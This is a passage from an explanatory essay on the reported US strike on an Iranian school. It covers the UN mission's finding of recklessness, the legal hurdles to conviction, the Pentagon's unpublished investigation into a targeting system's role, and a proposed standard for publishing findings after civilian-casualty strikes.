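Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". In September, the UN mission found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, the standard in article 57, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The mission called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

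The two positions differ less about the facts than they seem to. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but everyone involved could still have believed it was a military site. The dispute is over whether that belief was excusable. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the belief is hard to excuse, because the people who ignored the warnings had been told that the information might be wrong.

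A conviction would still be far off. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. Its finding concerns "the US", but a court would have to try a particular person. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness might not be enough, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that treaty. Families who sued in an American court would face the immunities Human Rights Watch described, which apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous.

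### What an outsider can establish

| Question | Public answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired? | The United States | Anonymous officials, the UN mission and Cooper's partial admission |
| Why this building? | Probably out-of-date records | Anonymous officials |
| What did Maven do? | It reportedly recommended the site, and people decided | People involved in the internal review |
| Who approved the target? | No official answer | The Pentagon has not published its findings |
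| Has anyone faced a penalty? | No official answer | The same |

The unanswered questions are the ones Article 36's element covers, and outsiders have asked them through most of the available channels. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The UN mission asked to meet American officials and got no response. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, three weeks after the elections.

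The Pentagon may have disciplined people for the strike without saying so, and it has legitimate reasons to protect intelligence sources. Nine months is not unusually long for a military inquiry. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the Ministry of Defence published its summary the following year. Readers can disagree with the summary's conclusions, but they can see the reasons for them, which is a form of accountability even without a punishment.

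The comparison suggests a standard that states could adopt without agreeing on anything about machines. They could promise to publish, within a fixed period after any strike that kills civilians, which office approved the target, how old the information was, what warnings the system gave and what has changed since. They could withhold names and sources. Any time limit, such as eighteen months, would be arbitrary, but outsiders could tell whether a government had met it.
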